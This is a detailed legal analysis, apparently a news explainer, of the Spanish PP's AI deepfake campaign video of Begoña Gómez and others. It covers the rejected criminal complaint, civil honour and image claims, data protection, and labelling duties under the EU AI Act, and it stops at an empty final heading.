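Judge María de Torres refused to admit Gómez's complaint because she saw no crime in the PP's video. In her view, nobody had harassed or humiliated Gómez, and the video was political criticism protected by freedom of expression. The press reported the order on Thursday 3 December, when Sánchez was already caretaker prime minister.

The judge's conclusion fits the Spanish Criminal Code, which has no offence of attributing invented words to someone. Her reasoning is less convincing where she relies on Gómez's continued campaigning for the Socialists. That helps to show that nobody was stalking Gómez, but a person can feel humiliated and still campaign.

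### What Gómez accused the PP of

Gómez filed the complaint within a week of the video's publication. EITB reported that she accused the party of "suplantación de imagen" (impersonating her image). *Pedro Sánchez anuncia una denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP* (Zahinos González, 2026) refers to her image in the summary but to her identity in the headline.

Neither phrase is the name of a crime in Spain. "Identity" suggests article 401 of the Criminal Code, on usurping another person's civil status. "Image" suggests a paragraph that parliament added in 2022 to article 172 ter, on harassment. That paragraph punishes anyone who uses a person's image without consent in advertisements or fake profiles and so causes "acoso, hostigamiento o humillación" (harassment, hounding or humiliation).

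The judge appears to have assessed the complaint under the harassment article. She found that "no ha existido hostigamiento ni humillación" (there was no hounding or humiliation), according to Público's *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP* (2026). Both terms are among the three nouns in the article's 2022 paragraph. The type of filing also supports this reading, because a simple criminal complaint can start a case for harassment but not for insult or calumny.

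De Torres is presumably an investigating judge in Madrid, where the PP has its headquarters. Leire Díez had filed her complaint against the PP with the National Court, which mostly handles terrorism, organised crime and large frauds. The court rejected it on 27 October because the dispute was "un tema personal" (a personal matter), according to *La Audiencia Nacional rechaza la querella de Leire Díez contra el PP* (Lillo, 2026).

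### What the judge decided

Two of the reported grounds concern Gómez herself. De Torres found no harassment or humiliation, and she noted that Gómez had taken part in the Socialist campaign. According to the order, as quoted in *El juzgado rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP* (Pozas, 2026), that "excluye el acoso, en nada se ha modificado su vida" (rules out harassment; her life has not changed at all). *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026) also reported this ground and named the judge.

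The other grounds concern the video. *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that De Torres considered it political criticism covered by freedom of expression, even though it attributed to Gómez a false sentence about her university post. The judge also found that the facts "no son constitutivos de tipo penal alguno" (do not amount to any criminal offence), Público reported. Rodríguez Corchado's headline describes the judge as protecting "electoral satire", but the other outlets wrote of free expression and political criticism, so "satire" may be the newspaper's word.

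The judge found that the PP's conduct doesn't match the definition of any offence and that the Constitution protects the video. Either of these two grounds about the video is enough to defeat the case, so an appeal would have to overcome both.

De Torres's ground about campaigning is unusual because a refusal to admit a complaint normally rests on the facts as the complaint describes them. Gómez filed more than two weeks before the official campaign opened, so De Torres probably relied at least partly on events after the complaint. Those events were public and are undisputed, so this is a small irregularity at most.

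### Harassment

Article 172 ter contains two offences that are easy to run together. The older one, from 2015, is stalking. The offender must act insistently and repeatedly, without legitimate authority, and must disrupt the victim's normal daily life. The conduct must also be of a type that the article lists:

- watching, following or seeking physical closeness to the victim;
- contacting or trying to contact her, directly or through others;
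- misusing her personal data to order goods or services, or to make other people contact her;
- attacking her freedom or property, or those of someone close to her.

A video on a party's account is none of these, because the PP was addressing voters, not Gómez. Repetition is also missing. Two videos in nineteen months are not an insistent campaign against one person, although Pozas's headline refers to "videos" in the plural and the PP had also used her likeness in its beach parody of March 2025. In its first judgment on stalking, in 2017, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had repeatedly called and approached a woman over about a week, because the episode was too short to force her to change her way of life.

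The judge's remark that Gómez's life was unchanged concerns this offence, which requires that the victim's life be altered. Parliament relaxed the requirement in 2022 by removing the word "seriously", but the victim must still show some disruption, which someone who carries on with a national campaign will struggle to prove.

The newer offence, from 2022, is much closer to what the PP did. It does not require repeated acts or a change in the victim's routine. It carries three months to a year in prison, or a fine. Gómez had not consented, and a synthetic face recognisable as hers is arguably still her image.

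It's less clear that the video was an "anuncio" (advertisement) as this paragraph uses the word. Parliament was mainly concerned with people who post a former partner's photograph on a dating site or in a fake advert for sex. A campaign video is an advertisement in everyday speech, but judges are not allowed to extend a criminal offence by analogy to conduct that parliament did not have in mind.

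Even if the video counts as an advertisement, the crime also requires that it caused harassment, hounding or humiliation. The point about campaigning is weak here, because Gómez's lawyer was complaining of humiliation, and her public appearances are little evidence of whether she was humiliated. A rule under which victims lose their case because they keep appearing in public would also be a bad one.

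De Torres could still have concluded from the video itself that it did not humiliate Gómez. The likeness says that if having a university chair because her husband is the president is for lefties, then "soy zurda" (I'm a leftie). That is unpleasant to hear in a copy of one's own voice, but it concerns her career and a dispute that newspapers had covered for more than two years, which is very different from a fake advert for sex.

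Gómez's complaint also faced a difficulty because it was against the party, and Spanish law makes parties criminally liable only for a fixed list of offences that does not include harassment. The case would have had to proceed against whoever made or approved the video instead. She did not need to name them, because identifying suspects is part of the investigation.

### Degrading treatment

Article 173.1 sets a prison term of six months to two years for degrading treatment that seriously undermines a person's moral integrity. Parties have been liable for this offence since 2022, so it was the easier way to pursue the PP itself. The difficulty is that the harm must be serious. Since 2015, lesser humiliations have been a crime only within a family or couple, with an exception since 2022 for sexual remarks.

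Spanish courts have applied the article to online content. In 2019 a Barcelona court sentenced a YouTuber to fifteen months in prison for giving a homeless man biscuits filled with toothpaste and publishing the video. In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz gave fifteen minors a year's probation for spreading AI-made nude pictures of girls in the town of Almendralejo. Their offences included crimes against moral integrity and crimes involving child sexual abuse images.

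The Almendralejo ruling shows that a deepfake can be degrading treatment even if nobody touches or threatens the victim. But the pictures in that case were sexual and the victims were children, whereas the PP's script gave Gómez a cynical line about her job. If that were enough for a prison sentence, much ordinary political comedy would also be punishable by prison.

### Insult and calumny

*Injuria* (criminal insult) is an act or expression that harms a person's dignity by damaging their reputation or self-esteem. Article 208 makes it a crime only if the public would regard it as serious. If the insult is a factual allegation, the speaker must also have known it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The maximum penalty is a fine.

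*Calumnia* (calumny) means accusing someone of a crime while knowing the accusation is false or with reckless disregard for the truth. If the accuser spreads it publicly, article 206 allows up to two years in prison.

These offences describe the harm in the video better than harassment does, because the complaint is essentially about Gómez's reputation. But a judge could not have pursued either offence on the basis of her filing. The law's exception for insults or accusations against public officials over their official duties did not apply, because Gómez was not an official. The finding that the video matched "no offence" therefore carries less weight for these offences than for harassment.

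A private prosecution would have had to deal with both the fake confession in the video and the accusation it repeats. Gómez never made the confession, and the PP obviously knew that. She denies that she got her post thanks to her marriage, but the PP believes or professes to believe that she did. Calumny and insult depend on the truth of the accusation, and neither offence directly covers an invented quotation that repeats an accusation the speaker thinks is true.

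The PP had some basis for its accusation, because a Madrid judge had been investigating Gómez since April 2024 on suspicion of influence peddling, among other things. The Civil Guard's later finding in her favour doesn't prove that the PP knew its accusation was false.

It is also doubtful that the line accuses her of a crime. Getting a job through a famous husband may be unfair without being illegal. Influence peddling requires using a personal relationship to sway an official into a decision that brings a financial benefit. The likeness of Gómez mentions no official or decision, although viewers who followed the news would have made the connection. A calumny claim would fit the lines about kickbacks better, but other likenesses speak those.

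Gómez also had a tactical reason not to allege calumny. Article 207 requires acquittal if the defendant proves that the person they accused committed the crime, so the PP could have turned the trial into a second inquiry into her university post.

### Impersonation

Under Article 401, usurping another person's civil status carries a sentence of six months to three years in prison. The courts read this narrowly, requiring the offender to take over the other person's identity with some permanence, not just for a moment, and to act as that person, for instance to exercise their rights.

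The PP published the video under its own name and never used Gómez's identity to sign a contract, open an account or deal with an authority. Spain has no general crime of digital identity theft, which is one reason parliament added the paragraph on fake profiles to the harassment article.

### The deepfake offence that Spain did not have

In March 2025 the government approved a bill on protecting minors online that would also have created an offence that mentions AI, for victims of any age. The new article 173 bis of the Criminal Code would have set a prison sentence of one to two years for spreading an AI-made image or voice of someone without their permission, in order to undermine their moral integrity. The material would have had to look real and simulate a sexual or seriously degrading situation.

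There is no sign that parliament passed the bill before its dissolution in October 2026. If it did not, the bill lapsed. Either way, a judge could not have applied the new offence to a video that the PP posted before the offence took effect.

The text would have removed some obstacles to Gómez's complaint, since it covers cloned voices and doesn't require an advertisement or a fake profile. She would still have had to show that the scene was seriously degrading and that the PP intended to undermine her moral integrity. The judge saw no humiliation in the video, so probably wouldn't have found both.

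A second bill concerned civil law, so it would not have made the video a crime. In July 2026 the government approved an update of the law on honour, privacy and one's own image to deal with social media and AI, according to a press conference transcript from La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office. Parliament had less than three months, including the summer break, to consider it before the dissolution, so it almost certainly lapsed too.

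### How courts weigh satire against honour

Article 20 of the Spanish Constitution protects freedom of expression and lists honour and one's own image among its limits. The Constitutional Court requires criminal judges to consider this freedom before they apply the definition of an offence. They may not convict someone who was exercising that freedom, even if that person intended to offend.

Judges consider the kind of statement, whom it concerned and how the speaker phrased it. Opinions do not have to be true, but someone who reports facts must have taken reasonable care to check them. People in public life must tolerate more criticism than others, especially on matters of public interest. The Constitution does not protect insults that add nothing to the message.

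Most of this favours the PP. Voters have a legitimate interest in whether a prime minister's wife benefited from his position, and the party made its point shortly before an election. The line contains no swear word or sexual remark. Gómez held no office, which gives her a stronger claim to protection than Sánchez would have. But her post was at a public university and had been in the news for years.

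Gómez's campaigning matters more here than it does for harassment. Someone who appears on stage for a party takes on a public role and must expect the party's opponents to answer. But the judge should count only what she had done by 21 October, when the PP posted the video, because her later appearances could not justify it retroactively.

Spanish law does not protect all humour. In 1995 the Constitutional Court upheld a conviction over "Hitler=SS", a comic that mocked Jewish victims of the Nazi camps. In a 2010 judgment it accepted that caricature can include satirically altered photographs of public figures, but added that the Constitution does not protect those made with the specific intention of denigrating the person. That exception is the best support for Gómez's argument that the PP only wanted to humiliate her. However, the video also answered a slogan that her husband had just launched,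 which makes it harder to argue that humiliation was its only purpose.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides Spanish judges, has gone further in protecting satire. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (January 2007), it considered a painting of public figures, including politicians, in sexual scenes. The artist had painted the bodies and added faces cut from newspaper photographs. Austrian courts banned the painting from exhibition after one of the politicians sued. The European court held, by four votes to three, that the ban violated freedom of expression. It described satire as a form of social commentary that exaggerates and distorts reality to provoke.

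The painting was much more insulting than the PP's video and, like the video, used real people's faces to show them doing things they hadn't done. But nobody could have mistaken it for a record of real events, because the bodies were obviously painted. A good deepfake has no such visible sign that it is fake.

### Do invented words change the balance?

A month later, in *Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News v. Austria*, the same court considered a case about an invented quotation. An Austrian magazine had published a satirical article about the public reaction to an accident in which the ski champion Hermann Maier broke his leg. The article falsely quoted his rival Stefan Eberharter as rejoicing that he would finally win something and hoping that Maier would break the other leg too. The Austrian courts convicted the journalist of defamation, partly because they thought ordinary readers might miss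 the irony.

The European court found a violation of free expression. It considered the piece recognisably satirical and thought readers would take the quotation, at most, as the journalist's opinion of Eberharter's character. This reasoning favours the PP, because a viewer who recognises the parody would take it as the party's opinion of Gómez rather than as an admission by her.

The United States Supreme Court reached a similar result in a closely comparable case, *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), though its ruling doesn't bind Spanish courts. The magazine had printed a fake interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother, and had labeled it a parody in small print at the bottom of the page. Falwell lost because no reasonable reader could have believed the story.

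Inventing a person's words is an old satirical device and does not by itself remove constitutional protection. But a cloned voice changes how people judge those words. Readers of the Austrian magazine saw a journalist's account of what Eberharter supposedly said and could judge it by its tone, while viewers of the PP's video seem to see and hear Gómez say the words herself. For a viewer who doesn't recognise the parody, the video becomes a false report that she confessed, rather than an opinion about her. The PP could not claim to have checked that report carefully, because it invented the confession.

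The free-expression ground therefore depends on whether an ordinary viewer could tell that the video was a parody. De Torres was probably right to side with the PP on the full version posted on its own account, since the six matching confessions show that it is a joke. A clip of Gómez alone is a harder case, but the PP would be criminally responsible for clips cut by other people only if it had intended or at least accepted that result.

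The faintness of the notice may matter under the EU's AI Act, which requires some disclosure even for satire, but it is weak evidence of a crime.

### What the refusal settles

De Torres declined to open a criminal investigation based on this complaint. She did not find that Gómez had spoken the words, that the accusation about her post was true or that the PP had respected her civil rights over her image.

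The refusal also means that no judge looked into how the party made the video. An investigation could have established who wrote and approved the script and why the notice was so faint. Staff messages might have shown whether anyone wanted to fool viewers. But a complainant is entitled to a reasoned decision, not an investigation, if the facts she alleges would not be a crime even if true. Investigating a party over lawful political speech would discourage such speech, particularly in the weeks before a vote.

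Gómez has three days from receiving the order to ask De Torres to reconsider, or five to appeal to the provincial court. Victims who were not parties to a case have twenty days to appeal its dismissal, and she could argue that this longer deadline also applies to a refusal to admit a complaint. Prosecutors can also appeal. There was no sign of an appeal by 5 December. The provincial court could order De Torres to investigate, but it could not convict anyone at this stage.

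Gómez could also still bring a private prosecution for insult or calumny, after the compulsory attempt at conciliation. The time limit for both offences is one year, so she has until October 2027. The PP would presumably cite De Torres's finding that the video was protected criticism, and Gómez would have to persuade a judge that the party was lying about her career, not only about what she had said.

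## What can the people depicted claim outside the criminal complaint?

Leire Díez was the first of the six people in the video to take the PP to court. The National Court refused to admit her private prosecution on 27 October, four days after she filed it. By mid-November she had turned to a civil court in Madrid, which summoned the PP to a conciliation hearing.

Most of the six people's possible complaints fit civil law better than criminal law. A person suing over honour or image doesn't have to prove bad intent and can sue the party itself. Gómez could still bring such a claim. Her best argument would be that the PP copied her face and voice without permission, not that it lied about her university post.

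### Díez's private prosecution

In the video, Díez's likeness admits to having "hired thugs" to get the judge Beatriz Biedma "out of the way", according to El Español's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). Biedma investigated Pedro Sánchez's brother, David, in Badajoz. Díez, whom the press calls the Socialists' *fontanera* (literally "plumber", meaning a fixer), is herself under criminal investigation.

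Díez asked for the video's removal and said that its false statements damaged her honour, according to The Objective's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). Her accusation of calumny had a firmer basis than Gómez's would have had, because hiring thugs against a judge is plainly a crime. To use truth as a defence, the PP would have to prove that Díez hired the thugs, not just that she worked against judges in some other way.

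The National Court's judge called the dispute a personal matter. The judge also thought Díez might have filed the case to distract from being a suspect herself, and saw "una utilización procesal anómala del procedimiento" (an anomalous use of the proceedings), Lillo reported. That wording suggests she filed it with the judge who was already investigating her.

Díez's motive is a weak reason for refusing the case. Suspects can be victims of calumny too, and a wish to change the subject doesn't change what the PP did. But she filed in the wrong court, because the National Court deals with calumny only in special cases, such as accusations against the king. She also filed so quickly that she can hardly have attempted conciliation first, which the law requires for calumny. The refusal therefore doesn't settle whether the PP committed an offence against her.

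### Was the conciliation hearing compulsory?

At a conciliation hearing, one side sets out its claim, the other answers, and an official tries to get them to agree. The official hears no evidence and does not rule on who is right.

Under article 804 of Spain's Criminal Procedure Act, a court cannot admit a private prosecution for insult or calumny against a private individual unless the accuser presents a certificate showing that they held a conciliation hearing with the accused or tried to. Article 278 allows a judge to take urgent steps to establish the facts without the certificate, but the judge must then suspend the case until the accuser provides it. Other offences, including the one against moral integrity that Díez also alleged, do not require conciliation.

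Díez could have sued the PP in civil court over the right to honour or the right to one's own image without a conciliation hearing first. Since April 2025, most people who want to sue in a Spanish civil court must first try to negotiate, for example through conciliation, but the law exempts claims that protect fundamental rights, which include these two.

El Plural's *Un juez cita al PP a un acto de conciliación* (2026) reported the summons on 17 November. Crónica Central identifies the court as Madrid's Civil Court No. 8, though its only source for the summons was El Plural. The court's name does not show which rule applied, because civil courts also hold the hearings required before a private prosecution.

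The hearing was probably the compulsory kind, because Díez had already accused the PP of calumny and needed a certificate to try again in the right court. The court's summons to the party suggests otherwise, because Spanish law does not make parties criminally liable for calumny. A new private prosecution would have to name the people who made or approved the video, and Díez would need to attempt conciliation with them. But she had accused the party itself in October and may have done the same again.

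Díez gained very little from the summons to the PP, which El Plural's headline attributes to a judge. A court clerk normally handles these requests and checks little beyond the formalities.

By 5 December there was no sign of an agreement or a new case. The law requires the hearing to take place within ten days after the court accepts the request, although busy courts often take longer. The PP had little reason to concede so close to the vote. If it missed the hearing without good cause, the law would treat the conciliation as attempted, and Díez would still get her certificate.

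She and Gómez would both be taking a risk by suing in the civil courts first if they still want a conviction for calumny. For offences that need a private prosecution, article 112 of the Criminal Procedure Act ends the criminal action if the victim brings only the civil claim arising from the offence. Lawyers can argue that an honour claim is independent of any offence, but that argument could fail.

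### Mínguez and the three who stayed out of court

Montse Mínguez also filed a complaint. El Plural reported that the courts had not ruled on it as of 17 November, and there is no sign of a decision since.

If Mínguez alleged harassment too, the part of Judge De Torres's reasoning that concerned Gómez's own life and campaign appearances would not apply to her case. The finding that the video was political criticism would easily apply, because Mínguez had been a party spokeswoman and so has to tolerate more criticism than Gómez does.

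El Plural named no other complainants, and there is no sign that José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, Santos Cerdán or José Luis Ábalos took legal action. They had good reason not to, because all three were involved in corruption cases and a lawsuit over an invented confession would have given the PP another chance to discuss the real allegations in court.

### What civil law protects

Organic Law 1/1982 lists the acts that count as unlawful intrusions. Three entries in article 7 matter for the video:

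- publishing a person's image, by any process, without consent;
- using a person's name, voice or image for advertising, commercial or similar purposes;
- alleging facts or expressing opinions that injure a person's dignity, by harming their reputation or self-esteem.

The law thus protects a face more widely than a voice, which it mentions only for advertising and similar uses. It dates from 1982, when an impressionist could copy a voice but nobody could manufacture one. Carolina Pina Sánchez, a partner at the Spanish law firm Garrigues, writes in *How to combat deepfakes and other synthetic content (III)* that synthetic content has revived the debate over whether the traditional legal tools adequately protect honour.

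Article 8 makes exceptions for people who hold public office or have a well-known or public profession. Anyone may publish pictures of them taken at a public event or in a place open to the public, and may use caricatures of them "in accordance with social custom". Under Article 2, protection also depends partly on how much of their life people have kept private by their own conduct.

The exceptions in article 8 apply to the right to one's own image. In honour claims, the courts weigh honour against freedom of expression, much as criminal judges do, but a civil claimant can win without showing that the defendant knew an accusation was false.

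A court can order the defendant to stop and ban any new publication of the material. It sets compensation according to how serious the harm was and how many people saw the material, and it can award the claimant any profit the defendant made. In an honour case, the court can also order the defendant to pay for publishing the judgment to an audience at least as large as the original one. The PP would presumably have to post it on the accounts that carried the video, which might harm the party more than the financial penalty.

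Under a separate procedure in a 1984 law, a person has seven days after publication to ask a media outlet to correct inaccurate facts. Even if that law covers a party's account, the deadline passed on 28 October. The deadline for a claim over honour or image is four years, so all six people have until October 2030.

### Would Gómez win a civil case?

Responsibility is simple to assign in this case because the PP published the video under its own name and defended it, although Chambers' *Defamation & Reputation Management 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, treats responsibility for AI-made content as complex.

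Gómez's claim over her honour is the weaker one, because the PP could again argue that it was criticising her on a matter of public interest, based on the criminal investigation. Gómez would answer that she never confessed, and that a confession harms a reputation more than an opponent's opinion does. This is true among viewers who believed the confession, but a court that watched the whole video would probably side with the PP, as De Torres did.

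The image claim is stronger because it does not depend on how Gómez got her post or on whether anyone believed the confession. The PP copied her face and voice without asking. Gómez held no public office, so she could also argue that the caricature exception does not cover her.

Gómez could add that a deepfake is not a caricature. Readers can recognize a caricature because the cartoonist exaggerates the person's features. The PP's deepfake was meant to resemble her closely. It exaggerated only the words, and a viewer has to know something about her to notice that.

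The use of her voice raises the question of whether a campaign video serves a purpose "similar" to advertising. This is a smaller obstacle than the word "advertisement" was in the criminal case, because the civil law also covers similar purposes. A party seeking votes uses much the same techniques as a company seeking customers. The PP would reply that the constitution protects political speech far more strongly than commercial speech.

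In December 2020 the Supreme Court upheld an award of 40,000 euros to the retired bullfighter José Ortega Cano against the satirical magazine *Mongolia*, which had put his face on an alien's body in a poster. Nobody could have mistaken the picture for a photograph, so the case helps Gómez by showing that a joke made with someone's face can be unlawful even if it deceives no one. However, the poster advertised a stage show, and the judges saw little in it that contributed to public debate, whereas the PP's video was about a prime minister's slogan and the scandals around him.

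A case against the broadcaster Atresmedia also depended on the purpose of the material. A woman gave an interview that became a viral clip, and the channel kept showing it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, she had agreed only to the interview, not to later uses of her image and voice. The court accepted repeats with real journalistic or documentary value, but found that entertainment programmes that exploited the clip's popularity had violated her right to her image.

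Gómez has a stronger position on consent than the woman in the entertainment show case, because Gómez never agreed to anything. Her position is weaker when it comes to the video's purpose, since a campaign video about the prime minister's circle has more public interest than a viral clip on an entertainment show. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court also treated honour and image as separate claims, so a claimant who loses on one can still win on the other.

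The PP's strongest argument is that a parody of Gómez has to be recognisable as Gómez, so a right to veto the use of her likeness would in practice let her block the parody itself. Politicians and their families could then use image rights to stop satire that honour law allows. According to Bot Mutiny, most of the nine legal experts El País consulted thought the video was lawful, given its label and satirical tone.

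That argument justifies a recognisable likeness, but it doesn't obviously justify one that is nearly indistinguishable from the real person. The PP could have kept the joke while making it obvious that the likeness was artificial, for instance with a drawn face or a large label throughout. A court could accept that the party had a right to mock Gómez and still find that it copied her more closely than the mockery required.

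The PP would probably still win, because Spanish courts protect political speech broadly. But the image claim has a real chance of succeeding, unlike the criminal complaint.

Compensation might be modest even if the people depicted won. The video's large audience would increase the sum, but the harm was much less serious than in cases about sexual images or a person's private life. Copies shared by others would also complicate the calculation. In the Atresmedia case, the woman submitted a psychological report describing anxiety, panic attacks and harassment at work. The judges did not hold the broadcaster responsible for the clip's entire spread online, but found that it had helped considerably to keep the clip notorious. The PP would likewise be liable mainly for its own posts rather than for every copy on WhatsApp.

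### The reform that parliament did not finish

On 13 January 2026 the government approved a draft law on honour, privacy and image that dealt with AI. The draft was to update the civil rules of 1982, so anyone who used manipulated images or voices without authorisation would have faced a lawsuit, not prison. ECIJA's *Spain* (2026), an article from a law firm, correctly describes such use as a civil infringement. Orain's *Deepfake, manipulated image or voice, has been considered a crime against honour* (2026), from a Basque news site, wrongly reported that the draft would "criminalize" it.

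The draft would have made it an unlawful intrusion to use AI to recreate or alter a person's appearance or voice without their consent. Gómez could then have made a claim over her voice without having to argue that a campaign video resembles advertising.

It also allowed creators to use AI likenesses of public figures in satirical, fictional or other creative work if they clearly stated that they had used AI. Under that rule, the argument over whether a realistic copy can be a caricature would have mattered much less. The PP could have defended the video as satire, but it would have had to show that its faint notice was a clear statement, which it probably could not have done. The same video with a large label would have been fairly safe, unless Gómez persuaded the court that she was not a public figure.

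Asking the party to label the video is a sensible compromise, because it leaves the joke alone and takes little effort. But a label at the edge of the picture disappears when somebody crops the video.

The January draft still had to go through consultation and return to the cabinet before the government could send it to parliament, according to Spain in English (2026). The cabinet approved it a second time in July, and the bill almost certainly lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October.

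A new government would have to introduce the reform again and could not apply it to a video from October 2026. After the election, the PP was considering a government with Vox, according to a headline in Público. Both parties use AI in their campaigns, so neither has an obvious reason to reintroduce the reform quickly.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether or not it is true. A synthetic face and voice that viewers recognise as Gómez's are therefore her personal data. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) took this view of synthetic images in a case it opened in 2025.

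The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities does not cover a party's campaign, so the PP needed a legal basis for using Gómez's personal data. It did not have her consent, so it would probably rely on its legitimate interest in criticising the government, which it would have to weigh against her interests. The electoral law lets parties use public data, but that would help the PP little.

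The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data probably do not apply to the deepfake. A face or voice counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow or confirm unique identification, as a phone does when it unlocks by recognising its owner's face. The PP was imitating Gómez rather than verifying her identity.

Her likeness also calls itself a leftie, and political opinions are another protected category. But the GDPR lifts that protection for opinions that people have clearly made public themselves, and Gómez openly supports the Socialists. The lines about kickbacks and thugs are harder for the PP to defend, because the regulation also restricts the use of data about criminal offences. The party would have to argue that an obviously fictional confession is not such data.

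The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. A fabricated confession is clearly inaccurate, but if the agency applied that rule strictly, most parody would be unlawful. The regulation requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and the right to erasure has an exception for free expression. The agency would therefore have to weigh data protection against free expression much as a civil judge would.

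A complaint to the agency still has practical advantages over a lawsuit. It is free and needs no lawyer, and the agency can investigate how the PP made the video, which no judge has done. The agency can impose fines of up to 20 million euros in the most serious cases, although a fine close to that would be very unlikely here. Only the courts, however, can award compensation.

The agency can be slow to act, since it has three months just to decide whether to take up a complaint. Its faster channel for urgent removals is for sexual or violent material.

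There is no sign that Gómez, Díez or anyone else complained to the agency. That was a missed opportunity, particularly for people who wanted to know who had approved the video and what recordings the PP had used to copy their voices. They could also have asked the PP directly, because the GDPR gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them and to learn where it came from. The organisation normally has a month to answer.

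## Did the EU AI Act require a label, and was the video's notice enough?

The AI Act very probably required the PP to label the video, and the notice at the bottom was probably too faint to comply. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has required organisations that make deepfakes to tell viewers that the content is artificial. This duty also applies to satire, though in a lighter form.

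The labelling duty, unlike the claims over honour and image, applies whether or not the video harmed Gómez or anyone else. The PP could therefore have broken the law by labelling the video badly, even if publishing it was otherwise lawful.

### Was the rule in force?

Two of the four transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act matter for a video like this one. Paragraph 2 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it as artificial. Paragraph 4 requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than private purposes, to disclose that any deepfake they make is artificial. Under paragraph 5, the disclosure must be "clear and distinguishable" and must reach people by the time they first see the content.

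These duties took effect eleven weeks before the PP posted the video. The EU had amended the Act only days before they took effect, through the digital omnibus, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The omnibus mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems. It changed the timing of article 50 only for providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August, who got until 2 December to start marking their output.

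That change delays only the marking duty in paragraph 2, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. An article from another law firm, DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), also notes that the deployers' duty applied from 2 August "without deferral". The change is easy to mistake for a general delay because the questions and answers on the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* mention the duties of providers and deployers together, then refer to a transitional period for existing AI systems.

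The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They are still the most detailed official reading of article 50, and a regulator would probably start from them.

Deployers do not have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August. The PP could not use this exception, because it copied the staging from a video Sánchez had only just posted.

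### Was the PP the deployer?

A political party can be a deployer, since the Act's definition covers any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, but campaigning is not a private activity. The PP was therefore a deployer if it used the AI system under its own authority.

The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for deciding to use AI and for how it is used, including its output. The deployer does not need to operate the software. An organisation is still the deployer when freelancers or contractors do the work on its behalf and under its control. Its individual employees have no separate duty.

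Press reports do not identify who produced the video. The PP had set up its own AI team in March 2025. If that team made the video, the party was clearly the deployer.

If an agency made the video, it would be slightly less clear that the PP was the deployer. In an example the Commission gives, a company that orders an advertisement is not a deployer if it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. That makes sense when an agency uses AI to fill in a background without telling the client, but it fits this video badly because the cloned faces and voices were the whole idea. Anyone at the PP who approved a script in which Gómez confesses must have known that she would not be reading it herself. Borja Sémper, the party's spokesman, also defended the use of digital tools as the party's own choice.

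The PP was therefore very probably the deployer, regardless of who did the technical work. People who forwarded the video to friends were not deployers, so they had no duty to label it.

### The marking that software reads

Providers have a separate duty to mark AI-made content, mostly in ways viewers can't see. According to DLA Piper, providers following the code of practice normally add at least two layers of marking. One is digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file that identifies the content as AI-made. The other is a watermark in the picture or sound that software can detect but people can't perceive. Providers add the watermark because metadata is easily lost when somebody edits or uploads a file.

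The PP could not have relied on such marking instead of a label, because the Commission requires deployers to use a label that people can see or hear without a special tool. A missing watermark would have been the provider's fault, unless the PP had built its own AI system, which is unlikely.

The press reports do not name the tool the PP used. If the tool was on the market before August, its provider did not have to mark its output until 2 December, three days after the election. The visible notice may therefore have been the only sign in the file during the campaign that the video was artificial.

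### Was the video a deepfake?

Under article 3(60) of the Act, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that somebody has made or altered with AI and that meets two conditions. It must resemble real people, things, places or events, and it must be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The video easily meets the resemblance condition. It recreated the faces and voices of six real people, as Barrionuevo reported, and journalists had no trouble recognising them. The European Commission requires a high level of similarity but not an identical copy. Its examples of deepfakes include an AI-generated video of a politician's lookalike giving a speech, and a podcast that uses clones of its regular presenters' voices.

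It is harder to say whether the video would falsely appear authentic. Sémper argued that the party had no malicious intent and that everyone could see what it was doing. His point about intent is irrelevant here because the Commission treats the test as objective, so a deployer can make a deepfake without wanting to deceive anyone.

His point about "everyone" is relevant, but it uses the wrong standard. The Act doesn't require chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission rejects that standard for deepfakes. It wants deployers to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to reach, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. If the content would look authentic to these groups, that may be enough to make it a deepfake.

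The PP could expect to reach a very mixed audience, because it posted the video on X, Instagram and TikTok, which all recommend posts to people who do not follow the account. The video had 1,383,910 views on X by 28 October, according to *The Small Print* (2026), an article and short film from Token Runner, a site that explains AI. *The Small Print* also cites the news agency Europa Press for more than 500,000 views on Instagram and more than 200,000 on TikTok by 22 October. Those viewers surely included some of the people unused to AI whom the minister Óscar López was worried about.

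Deployers do not have to anticipate everything that other people do with their content. For example, the Commission says that a company that puts a deepfake in its newsletter need not assume that the general public will see it. This limit helps the PP little, because a party posts campaign videos publicly and hopes that people will share them. The PP could more reasonably say that it did not foresee somebody taking the few seconds showing Gómez out of context.

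The notice should not count when deciding whether the video looked authentic. If it did, a well-labelled deepfake would not appear authentic, so it would not be a deepfake and would not need the label.

The video showed realistic people talking to a camera, which politicians do every day. Without the notice, at least some viewers would probably have taken it for real, so it was very probably a deepfake.

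### What the notice looked like

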